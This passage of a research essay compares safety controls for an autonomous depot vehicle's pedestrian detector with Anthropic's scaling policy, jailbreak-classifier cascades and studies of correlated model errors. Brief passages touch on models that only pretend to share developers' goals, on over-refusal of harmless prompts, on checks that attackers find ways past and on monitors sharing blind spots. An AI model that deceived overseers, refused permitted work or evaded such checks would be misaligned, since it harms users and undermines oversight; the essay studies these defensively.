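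NHTSA also pointed to how fast the technology was improving. In an IIHS test at 70 kilometres an hour, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target in every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. That is strong evidence that performance can improve quickly, but the mandate may not have caused the improvement. IIHS, which publishes ratings for car buyers, says manufacturers responded to the tougher test it introduced in 2024.

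On cost, NHTSA replied that the Alliance's estimate included head-up displays and laser scanners, which the rule did not require and which made up much of the $4,200. The agency's own estimate assumed that only 5% of new vehicles would need an extra radar, but it calculated that the rule would still be well worth its cost if half of them did. It also accused the carmakers of contradicting themselves by calling the rule impracticable while pricing the equipment needed to comply. This last point is weaker, because a rule can be impossible to meet with the hardware now in most cars but possible with better hardware.

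The carmakers were right about one test, in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. The Alliance calculated that the system in a very narrow car would have only 0.15 seconds to react if all the positions were the least favourable the test permitted. NHTSA checked the calculation, agreed that the test was stricter than it had intended, and changed the permitted positions.

Toyota and Volkswagen also asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 kilometres an hour. The agency refused. It calculated that each year this would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries to pedestrians, 31 more moderate ones, 3 more serious ones and one more death. Preventing these made up 4.9% of the rule's benefit to pedestrians, so the easier standard would have kept about 95% of that benefit.

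A very small manufacturer may gain little from falling costs. Glickenhaus, which makes about 30 of the affected vehicles a year, told NHTSA that suppliers had no ready-made system it could adapt and that calibrating one would take millions of miles of driving. NHTSA expected small firms to be able to buy existing systems and gave them an extra year. It suggested that Glickenhaus apply for a temporary exemption if it could not buy one.

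The rule has not taken effect, so nobody yet knows what compliance will cost. The Alliance challenged it in court in January 2025, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The court put the case on hold the next month, and it was still on hold in April 2026. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* quotes the agency's head as saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that called the extension an "unnecessary delay".

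NHTSA took these two positions under different presidents, so part of the change may be political, but the new test results also suggest that it was too confident in 2024. If the proposal becomes final, it will ease some of the pressure that was supposed to bring costs down. By the agency's figures, pedestrians would lose about as much benefit from two years without the rule as from 40 years of allowing low-speed contact. A slightly easier standard that arrived on time would have protected more people, although carmakers might have opposed it too.

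So far, the rule gives only partial support to the idea that mandates make controls affordable. The carmakers' highest cost estimate was inflated, and their systems improved quickly in at least one demanding test. But some difficulties remain, including braking for people in poor light, and the depot has the same problem with people in dark coats at dusk.

### What the depot could use

The depot cannot simply copy Anthropic's cascade. In a data centre, many conversations share the same machines, so the operator pays for the average load, which is 0.43 in the example above. A vehicle's computer has to be large enough for its busiest moment. If somebody steps into the road, both stages have to finish in time for the vehicle to brake, and the computer needs capacity for

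0.33 + 1 = 1.33

A cascade would need a third more computing capacity than the second stage alone, even though it would use less energy on an empty road.

A probe avoids this problem because it needs very little computation, even at the busiest moment. But to add one, the depot would need access to the detector's activations, which some suppliers do not disclose. The supplier could install a probe itself, but it might not work well. The monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues built also reads a detector's internal state with little computation, but it gives far too many false alarms for the depot. Probes probably work better on language models because a model that is explaining how to make a weapon has to represent the subject in its activations, while a detector that misses a person in a dark coat may contain hardly any trace of that person.

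Anthropic's savings were also in computation, while the depot's largest expense is verification. The researchers still needed between 198,000 and 695,000 test attempts for each of their four designs. For the example fleet of twelve vehicles, hardware would use £24,000 of the £36,000 ceiling, leaving £12,000 for verification. The £400,000 verification cost would need to fall 33-fold to meet that limit before the depot had to adopt the ensemble.

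Anthropic reduced computing cost by nearly that much, but cheaper computation would not reduce the 3 million real encounters that the depot's trials require. Software that writes proofs might replace some of the testing for a component with only a few inputs, but there would still be no specification that the pedestrian detector could be proved to meet.

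## The view that organisations and competition set the limit

On the organisational view, many controls are missing even though engineers know how to build them, because the company that would use them lacks the access, staff or time, or expects a less careful competitor to overtake it. For example, the supplier of the depot's detector may know how to add a probe but refuse because it does not want outsiders to see how its model works. The aftermath of the Tempe crash supports this view, since Uber and Volvo resolved the conflict between their braking systems within nine months of the death.

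### What a supplier has to disclose

A supplier has a sound commercial reason to refuse to share its detector. The detector is a file of parameters that may have taken years of data collection to produce, and a competitor with a copy would have the product. Heyn and colleagues came across one such refusal in their interviews.

How much this matters depends on the control. For the depot's seven candidates, the operator would need roughly the following.

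| Candidate control | What the depot needs from the detector's supplier |
|---|---|
| Speed limit | Nothing |
| Remote operator | Nothing |
| Second type of sensor | Nothing, if the scanner can trigger the brakes by itself |
| More testing | The detector's answer for each picture, and notice of every change to the model |
| Runtime monitor | Only the answers if it checks outputs, but the activations if it checks the internal state |
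| Ensemble | Enough about the training pictures to judge whether the detectors will miss the same people |
| Formal verification | The network's design and all its parameters |

Secrecy therefore pushes a buyer towards controls that work outside the ML component. The depot loses little by going without formal verification, since the available proofs give almost no assurance about detecting people in dark coats. Secrecy does more harm to the ensemble, because an operator who buys detectors from three suppliers may think they are independent when all three companies trained on the same public image dataset.

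A contract can solve much of this problem. The supplier could let an independent assessor examine the model in confidence, or run the checks itself and hand over the results. A customer ordering 1,000 vehicles can insist on such terms, but one ordering twelve probably has to accept the standard contract. A control can therefore be available to one buyer but not another, even though the technology is the same.

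### Scarce specialists and slow procedures

Bloomfield and colleagues want a hazard analysis to involve the system's users, safety specialists, and specialists in autonomous systems and ML, including people who know the particular type of model. They list ten problems that could undermine a hazard analysis, and one is that these people are hard to find. For that problem, they suggest training staff and enlarging the team. For five of the other nine, such as identifying causes and estimating how often an ML component fails, their suggested remedies include consulting the same people.

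Two separate experts are a poor substitute for people who understand both safety engineering and machine learning, because each expert needs to know enough to question the other. A safety engineer who has never trained a network might read a confidence score of 0.9 as a 10% chance of error. An ML developer might report that the detector finds 99% of people without asking whether the 1% it misses are all crossing the road at dusk.

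The analysis also takes a lot of labour. Besides looking for controls against every cause, the team may have to review its results each time the system moves to a new environment, as Bloomfield and colleagues suggest. Suppose the depot's team has identified 40 causes and spends ten minutes considering each of the seven candidates against each cause:

40 × 7 × 10 minutes = 2,800 minutes, or about 47 hours

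With five people, that is 233 hours of work, or nearly six weeks for one full-time employee. That total excludes the 21 pairs of controls that might conflict. If the company gives the five people only two days, they will get through about a third of the combinations. Some useful controls will then never be considered, so nobody will record a reason for rejecting them.

Approval adds delay after the analysis is finished. Bloomfield and colleagues note that different levels of risk may need sign-off at different levels of an organisation. If the depot retrains its detector twice a year and each approval takes two months, it spends four months of every year running a detector that its engineers have already improved. The engineers may stop proposing small improvements. A quicker approval might miss a new fault, but a company with more reviewers could shorten the delay without checking any less.

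These obstacles are plausible and familiar to people who do this work, though Bloomfield and colleagues do not measure how many controls each one eliminates. Money also reduces most of them, because a large operator can hire specialists, pay for a longer analysis and negotiate with suppliers. If organisational obstacles were only a matter of resources, the richest AI companies should have few of them.

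### Getting one control into service at Anthropic

Anthropic has plenty of money and ML specialists, but it still found its weapons classifiers hard to deploy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes the work that remained after researchers had built them. Holden Karnofsky led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, but he wrote this account in his own name.

Staff had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve Claude to customers, and keep those systems fast and cheap as the classifiers changed. They had to answer customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. They also had to persuade the companies that offer Claude on other platforms to run the same checks. These jobs fell to departments with different managers, priorities and opinions about what was dangerous.

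Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very like its policy. The policy made the goal official, so a department could no longer treat it as another department's responsibility. Karnofsky worked on the programme he is judging, and we can't observe how Anthropic would have done without the policy. His account is still good evidence that a working design can fail inside a capable company, because he describes specific tasks that any one department could have neglected.

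In Karnofsky's account, controls also compete for staff. Anthropic put great effort into limiting how much data could leave its network, because anyone stealing a model would have to move a very large file. He considers this a reasonable bet but worries that it drew effort away from many small, unglamorous security improvements. He is also unsure whether the protection against weapons questions was worth all the attention it got.

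### The policy of 2023 and the rewrite of 2026

The policy that Karnofsky credits is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. It required a stated set of safeguards if a model reached a stated level of capability, such as being able to help substantially with making biological weapons. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 covers the misuse of models by people with fairly modest resources, as well as the theft of a model's parameters.

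Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. At first, Anthropic's commitment allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The policy's second version broadened the exception, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent ones.

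Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. It will also publish Risk Reports on its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public but non-binding goals. The industry recommendations include stronger measures that Anthropic previously presented as its own commitments, and Anthropic no longer commits to a pause.

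According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy started from strict future safeguards, which the company could relax if competitors did not match them. The new policy starts from weaker ones, which the company will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use, and it promised to try to match a competitor's more effective safeguard when the cost is similar.

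Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The higher safety levels might also be "outright impossible to implement without collective action".

The uncertainty about thresholds was greatest in biology. Claude passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. A company that stopped on evidence like this would have trouble convincing its competitors to stop as well.

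Karnofsky adds that, under Anthropic's old policy, if staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to pause, which could badly damage it. As a result, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were less capable or safeguards more advanced than they might be, though he thinks staff made no unreasonable decisions.

### How feasible ASL-3 was

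Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and says it implemented them on its own and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". The classifiers' computing cost has since fallen to about 1%, which makes the claim about cost more convincing now than it would have been then.

According to its log of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the safeguards, and called the change a minor revision. The earlier text explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new text excluded every sophisticated insider, along with anyone a state had compromised.

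Some staff had believed the ASL-3 standard was meant to stop even expert employees with authorised access from stealing a model. Karnofsky considers that unrealistic in the time they had. He may be right, but then ASL-3 proved feasible partly because Anthropic left out the thieves hardest to stop. The experience shows that a rich company can afford good classifiers and better security, but it is weaker evidence of whether the company could have met the more demanding version of the standard.

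### Three meanings of "infeasible"

Anthropic's main example of an impossible safeguard is SL5, the highest of the security levels that RAND, an American research institute, has defined for protecting model parameters. SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Anthropic quotes RAND's finding that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

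According to Williams and Freund, the security standard that Anthropic moved to the industry list was SL4, which is one level below SL5 and would protect against theft by states. RAND's finding that nobody can reach SL5 does not show that nobody can reach SL4, so Anthropic needs a different argument to justify dropping its own commitment to SL4, based on what it would lose by trying to reach it.

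People in this dispute use words like "impossible" and "unachievable" for three situations. Sometimes nobody knows how to build the safeguard. Sometimes one company cannot put the safeguard in place alone, because it needs a government's help or because the danger also comes from other companies' models. And sometimes a company could adopt it but would fall behind its competitors.

| Goal | Sense in which it is infeasible | Evidence |
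|---|---|---|
| SL5 security now | Nobody can do it | RAND's finding, as quoted by Anthropic |
| SL5 security later | One company cannot do it alone | RAND expects it to need help from the national security community |
| Low catastrophic risk across the industry | One company cannot do it alone | Other developers' models add to the risk |
| Protection from state-backed theft within about two years | One company could try, but would lose ground | Karnofsky sees no way except a pause, or security so strict that it would slow the company about as much |
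| ASL-3 as defined in May 2025 | Feasible | Anthropic has used it since then |

The evidence that nobody can implement a safeguard is strongest for SL5, because it comes from an outside institute that does not sell AI models. Companies cannot buy a safeguard that has not been invented, however much they spend. There may also be no way yet to control AI systems much more capable than people. Karnofsky writes that researchers may end up understanding the danger from such systems very well, or may be left with an educated guess.

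If the goal is low risk for the whole world, it is almost true by definition that one company cannot achieve it alone. If five companies can each build a dangerous model, perfect safeguards at one don't remove the risk from the other four. But that company is still responsible for protecting its own model, just as the depot's operator has to control its own vehicles even though it cannot make every warehouse in Britain safe.

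A company can weigh falling behind its competitors against the benefits of a safeguard. HSE lets a company count lost production when it argues against a control, but not its own financial weakness. A developer that applied the same reasoning would have to estimate how far it would fall behind and how much risk the safeguard would remove. Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky gave such an estimate in February. Karnofsky said only that a pause for this purpose could last years.

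### The argument over broken promises

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, accepts much of the reasoning but still thinks Anthropic broke its word. He writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on the policy's promises, and that breaking them made future trust and coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between AI companies and governments. If the promise to pause depended on what competitors did, Anthropic should have said so prominently from the start. Other developers will now find it easier to refuse costly safeguards, since the company best known for caution has said it can't hold back alone.

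He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, who says that its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but he objects that Anthropic benefited from a promise it was never likely to keep. The critics' strongest point is therefore about trust, and it would hold even if every claim about feasibility were correct.

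Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision and that he never expected it to produce a voluntary pause. He wanted it to make companies work harder on safeguards and to give governments something to copy. But he accepts that people could easily read it as a binding commitment and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz also quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who says that he and colleagues made the commitments sound more ironclad than they should have and calls this poor judgement.

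Karnofsky argues more broadly that a goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The effort to block weapons questions had urgency because staff thought they could succeed. Preparing for ASL-4 lacked that urgency because the goals were so daunting that staff could only gamble on unlikely solutions or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline was far away. On this account, an infeasible requirement can reduce the number of controls a company adopts by using up effort that could have gone into feasible ones.

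Some early evidence supports this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 deadline, the company had built an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons classifiers. The aim was to match or beat everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could solve this research problem when it set the goal. Another goal, completed by April, was only to launch some ambitious security projects. The company chooses these goals and judges its own progress, so it could meet them all and still neglect a more important safeguard.

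Mowshowitz doubts that such goals will create as much pressure as the threat of having to stop. Karnofsky says governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz replies that, if so, a company that stops committing to difficult safeguards makes it less likely that anyone will require them.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They compare three choices. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the third choice because they think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. Even so, they expect the change to make Anthropic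 more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

They also point out that a company that blames a collective problem should push hard for regulation, and that Anthropic seemed to push less hard than its own argument required. Karnofsky's description of the competition strengthens this criticism. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity, so he says the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which two rivals would both be better off if both held back. If those companies would also refuse a joint pause, a voluntary agreement could not restrain them, and only governments could.

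### What happened when the thresholds came closer

None of the changes Anthropic has described since February restores the commitment to pause. According to its log, version 3.1 in April clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's current policy page also lists version 3.4, from 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two thresholds and to the coverage, redaction and review of the reports.

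One of the thresholds that had worried Karnofsky was AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. He had understood the old policy to require protection from state-backed theft at about this level. In a securities filing of 10 November, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

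The old commitment might not have applied even then, because it depended on what a particular model could do. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. But the filing shows that a conflict between the old safeguards and the company's pace was close, as Karnofsky had warned.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". On 30 November he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly to secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment,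 meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No security incident had forced the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay gives up nearly half of it. This is the best evidence so far about the harm to a company of losing ground, and it supports both sides. Competition made the delay a serious disadvantage, as Anthropic had argued in February. But the company accepted that disadvantage without a law or an agreement with its competitors, so it can still adopt some safeguards that make it lose ground.

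The effects of a delay of weeks are a poor guide to those of a delay of years. With the same three-month lead, a company that paused for a year would end up about nine months behind a rival that kept going. Whether that would make the world less safe depends on how much a company can do for safety when it is behind. Anthropic believes that in that position it would lose much of its ability to do safety research and influence others.

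Amodei (2026) thinks competition can spread good practice as well as discourage it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like Anthropic's within months of the first one. Amodei says the leading company has more of this influence, but concedes in a footnote that companies behind it have some too.

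Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, emphasises that concession. If Anthropic can influence others from second place, it has less reason to stay in front, where it also drives its competitors to move faster. In April he had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. In December he wrote that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

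Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A worldwide halt may be infeasible because no company can impose one on the rest. He considers it undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Someone who rejected those reasons would have to treat a halt as a safeguard that is hard to arrange, and would want governments to try to arrange it.

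His own proposal is a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside the companies, and limit the speed of development. Such a law would address much of the criticism from Williams and Freund. It would also make delay less of a competitive disadvantage. If every American developer had to wait six weeks to secure a model, none would fall behind another, although they could still fall behind developers abroad.

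## Whether a smaller set of controls still protects

If the depot can adopt only three of its seven candidate controls, the protection it loses depends mostly on which three it keeps and whether they fail in the same situations. Three controls that fail in different situations can protect people as well as five that sometimes fail together.

### Five sensors with a shared weakness

Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of five sensors that each have precision and recall of 0.9. This means that 90% of the objects a sensor reports are really there, and that it reports 90% of the objects that are there. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each sensor is right 90% of the time. If the sensors make their mistakes independently, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

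0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.9914

The terms give the chance that none of the five sensors is wrong, that one is wrong (five ways) and that two are wrong (ten ways). The majority is wrong in 0.9% of cases, compared with 10% for a single sensor.

Now add a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several controls at once. As an invented figure, say that 2% of cases defeat all five sensors, perhaps because someone in a dark coat is standing against a dark wall. In the other 98%, the sensors work as before:

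0.98 × 0.9914 = 0.972

The error rate has more than tripled, from 0.86% to 2.84%. Extra sensors do little to bring it down again.

| Number of sensors | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, with the 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 97.9% |

With the common cause of failure, no number of sensors can be right more than 98% of the time. Three independent sensors are right as often as five that share this weakness, so a team could drop two of its five without losing accuracy if the remaining three were different enough to remove the common cause.

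Some shared causes of failure are easier to notice than others. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that rain degrades many sensors, but probably in different ways, so their readings will differ and the system can detect the problem. But if the training data never included a kind of object, every sensor may miss it, and the readings will all match in showing nothing there. They therefore want evidence about possible shared causes before anyone claims the sensors are independent, or at least a limit on how far the sensors depend on each other.

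### How independent separate models are

Language models provide the best measurements of shared mistakes, because researchers can easily give many of them the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

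effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between the mistakes of two models. If φ is 0, nine models are worth nine votes, and if φ is 1, they are worth one. The measured value was 0.391, which gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, whereas a majority vote of nine independent models of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single model scored 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases.

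This is partly good news for a team that has to cut its list, because five of the nine models were worth 1.96 votes on average, so dropping the other four made very little difference. But the models' mistakes may overlap less than they appear to, since people often disagreed about the questions too, and some of the shared "mistakes" may have been reasonable answers.

Buying checks from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike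 and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. A team that upgrades each of its checks may therefore gain less than it expects, because the mistakes that remain are more likely to be shared.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those figures probably overstate how much the models share weaknesses, because when an unlikely event happens, even good independent forecasts all err in the same direction.

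### Whether a tight budget favours shared weaknesses

A control is often cheap because it reuses something the system already has. At the depot, a second detector trained on the same pictures needs no new data, and a monitor that reads the detector's output needs no new sensor. Both still depend on the camera, and the second detector may miss the same dark coats. The laser scanner doesn't need the camera, but the depot has to buy twelve. If the depot chose by price alone, it could easily end up with several controls that fail together.

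Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for this pattern among seven methods of making advanced AI systems behave as intended. They listed seven conditions under which such methods might fail and judged which methods each would affect. Three of the cheapest methods (training on human ratings, training on another model's ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one) were vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Dung and Mai think these methods overlap because they rely on the same standard training process.

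The more expensive methods avoided most of these conditions. One of them is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing its own goals. Its clearest weakness in the analysis is that developers may not be willing to pay for it.

Representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activations, is an exception in Dung and Mai's analysis. It costs little but was vulnerable to only two of the seven conditions. They suggest pairing it with debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In theory, the pair covers every condition except the model generalising dangerously from its training. These are Dung and Mai's judgements, and nobody has tested whether the two methods work together.

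Anthropic's probe, which adds almost no computation, is another exception, and this one has been tested. Its errors overlapped less with the main classifier's than a second classifier's did. A tight budget makes shared weaknesses more likely, but a team that looks for different kinds of cheap controls may find some.

### Controls that interfere with each other

Controls that a team can adopt separately may not work together. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained over 1,000 image classifiers to test six pairs of protections. Each pair combined a way to prove who owns a model or its data with either adversarial training or differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any single picture.

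| Proof of ownership | With private training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark: the model memorises set answers to 100 odd pictures | Conflict: the model forgets most of the answers | Conflict: the model handles altered pictures less well |
| Marked data: tiny changes to a tenth of the training pictures | Works, though less well | Conflict: the mark disappears |
| Fingerprint: a comparison of how two models separate their classes | Works | Works |

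A watermark depends on the model memorising a few pictures, which private training is designed to prevent. With private training on the CIFAR-10 images, the model's accuracy on the watermark pictures fell from 97% to 12%. Adversarial training alters every picture, which erases the tiny marks. The researchers tried weakening one protection to save the other, but found no setting that kept both useful. Training the watermark separately removed its conflict with private training on two of the three sets of images, although the model may then no longer count as fully private.

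*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) tested 30 more pairs of protections on two sets of images. It counted a pair as conflicting if, on either image set, either protection worked worse than it did alone. Eight pairs conflicted, and adjusting the settings fully resolved only one of those conflicts. The tests left out ten pairs in which both protections change the training process, and those are probably more likely to conflict.

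Duddu and colleagues attribute most conflicts to two causes. Sometimes the later protection removes a weakness that the earlier one relies on. For example, a watermark is a hidden response, so a tool that removes hidden responses from a model will often remove the watermark too. At other times, the later protection overwrites the earlier one's changes. A simple rule based on these causes correctly predicted the result for 27 of the 30 pairs, so a team could use it to rule out bad combinations before testing them. The researchers also tried five three-way combinations, all of which worked.

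These experiments used small classifiers, and many of the protections guard a company's property or people's privacy rather than physical safety. The results still matter to the depot because different companies may add protections without telling each other. Szyller and Asokan describe a case in which one company sells marked data, another adds a watermark during training, and the customer wants adversarial training, which conflicts with both.

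The depot can avoid this kind of conflict by choosing controls outside the model, such as a speed limit or a laser scanner, which don't change the detector's parameters. These controls can conflict in other ways, as Uber and Volvo found when both wanted to use the same radar frequencies.

### Controls that cause new failures

The watermark is also a well-measured example of a control that introduces a new failure. Szyller and Asokan's adversarially trained classifier correctly classified about 82% of altered CIFAR-10 pictures without the watermark. When they added the watermark's 100 pictures to the 50,000 used for training, its accuracy on altered pictures fell to 65%, so it made nearly twice as many errors. This surprised the researchers, because they had chosen watermark pictures very unlike the other training pictures. They suspect that the random labels on the watermark pictures made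 the classifier easier to mislead.

The watermark worked well throughout, so a team that tested only the watermark would have approved it. Fingerprinting was the only method without a conflict, but it sometimes identified a model as stolen when its owner had trained it independently on similar data, which could lead to false accusations.

Uber's one-second braking delay is an example from a fatal accident, since it used up most of the time left before the Tempe crash.

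A control that protects against one risk can worsen another, and teams have to look for these side effects because there is no complete list of them. *SoK* (2023), a survey of the problem, identifies many interactions that nobody has measured. *Amulet* (2025) describes free software for measuring them and notes that adversarial training can increase risks to privacy and fairness. A control with serious side effects may do more harm than good, in which case a smaller set without it is safer.

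### Two, four or six checks on a language model

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how many controls to keep. Luo and Han studied 15 ways to stop people from getting a language model to produce harmful content. Some check the user's request, some reword it, and some check the model's answer. They discarded those that made the model much less useful, then tested the rest against five types of misuse attempt, allowing each type the same number of tries before and after adding the controls. They recommend three combinations.

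| Priority | Number of checks | Fall in successful misuse | Change in usefulness | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 6 | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds |
| Usefulness | 4 | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| Low memory use | 2 | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

Usefulness here means how often another model rated the answers to ordinary requests above a standard set of answers. The smallest combination of checks reduced usefulness the most, so having fewer checks did not make the model more helpful.

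Choice often mattered more than number. The best pair of answer checks reduced misuse by 83.7%, while two sets of three managed only 83.2% and 79.0%. The checks also failed together. Three of them reduced misuse by 67.0%, 70.8% and 67.2% when used alone. If their failures had been independent, the share of misuse left after all three would have been about

0.330 × 0.292 × 0.328 = 3.2%

The actual share was 13.3%, four times as high. The comparison is rough because each figure averages different types of attempt, but it shows the same pattern as Kohli's panel.

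The number of checks still made a difference. Two checks left 13.3% of the original misuse and six left 2.6%, so a developer that could run only two would let through about five times as much. Going from four checks to six roughly halved the remaining misuse but more than quadrupled the delay. A two-second delay is a nuisance in a conversation, but in that time a vehicle at the depot would travel 15 metres at full speed.

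Luo and Han measured protection on two older models, then repeated the test on newer small models from OpenAI and Google, where the combinations reduced misuse by 85% to 100%. They also gave the newer models 250 harmless prompts that might look suspicious. Without the checks, the models refused none. They refused 7% to 8% with the combinations of four and six checks, and 1.2% with the pair of checks.

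Each misuse attempt was a single message, and the researchers chose the attempts because they had worked against unprotected models. An attacker who knew which checks a company used might succeed more often. Luo and Han also chose the best checks at each stage before combining the stages, so they may have missed two mediocre checks that work well together.

### What the depot should measure

A team could use these results to argue for a short list, since most extra controls repeat what it already has. But a control it drops may have been the only protection against a particular cause. Both can be true of the same list, as a few causes at the depot show.

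| Cause | Candidates that might still prevent a collision |
|---|---|
| Person in a dark coat at dusk | Laser scanner, speed limit, perhaps the remote operator |
| Mud on the camera | Laser scanner, speed limit, runtime monitor if it notices the blurred picture |
| Worn brake | Speed limit |

If the depot kept only the ensemble, the runtime monitor and more testing, those three controls probably wouldn't stop a vehicle for the person in the dark coat. Keeping only the laser scanner and the speed limit would give it some protection against every cause in the table. The team can check this on paper by crossing out each control it plans to drop and looking for causes with none left.

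The paper check cannot show whether two controls that cover the same cause will fail together. Dark cloth may reflect less laser light, for example, so the scanner might share some of the camera's weakness. To find out, the team needs to know how often the scanner misses a person whom the detector has already missed:

chance that both miss = chance that the detector misses × chance that the scanner misses when the detector has missed

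If the detector and the scanner each miss one person in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both would miss the same person once in a million encounters. But if the scanner misses one in five of the people the detector misses, both will fail once in 5,000 encounters, 200 times as often.

The team should count only dangerous errors. Kohli's formula treats all mistakes alike, so two detectors that brake for different shadows could look fairly independent even if they missed the same people. *JuryProbe* (2026) takes the narrower approach with panels of fact-checking language models, measuring how often they approve the same false claim. It sends the riskiest approvals to a further check against sources.

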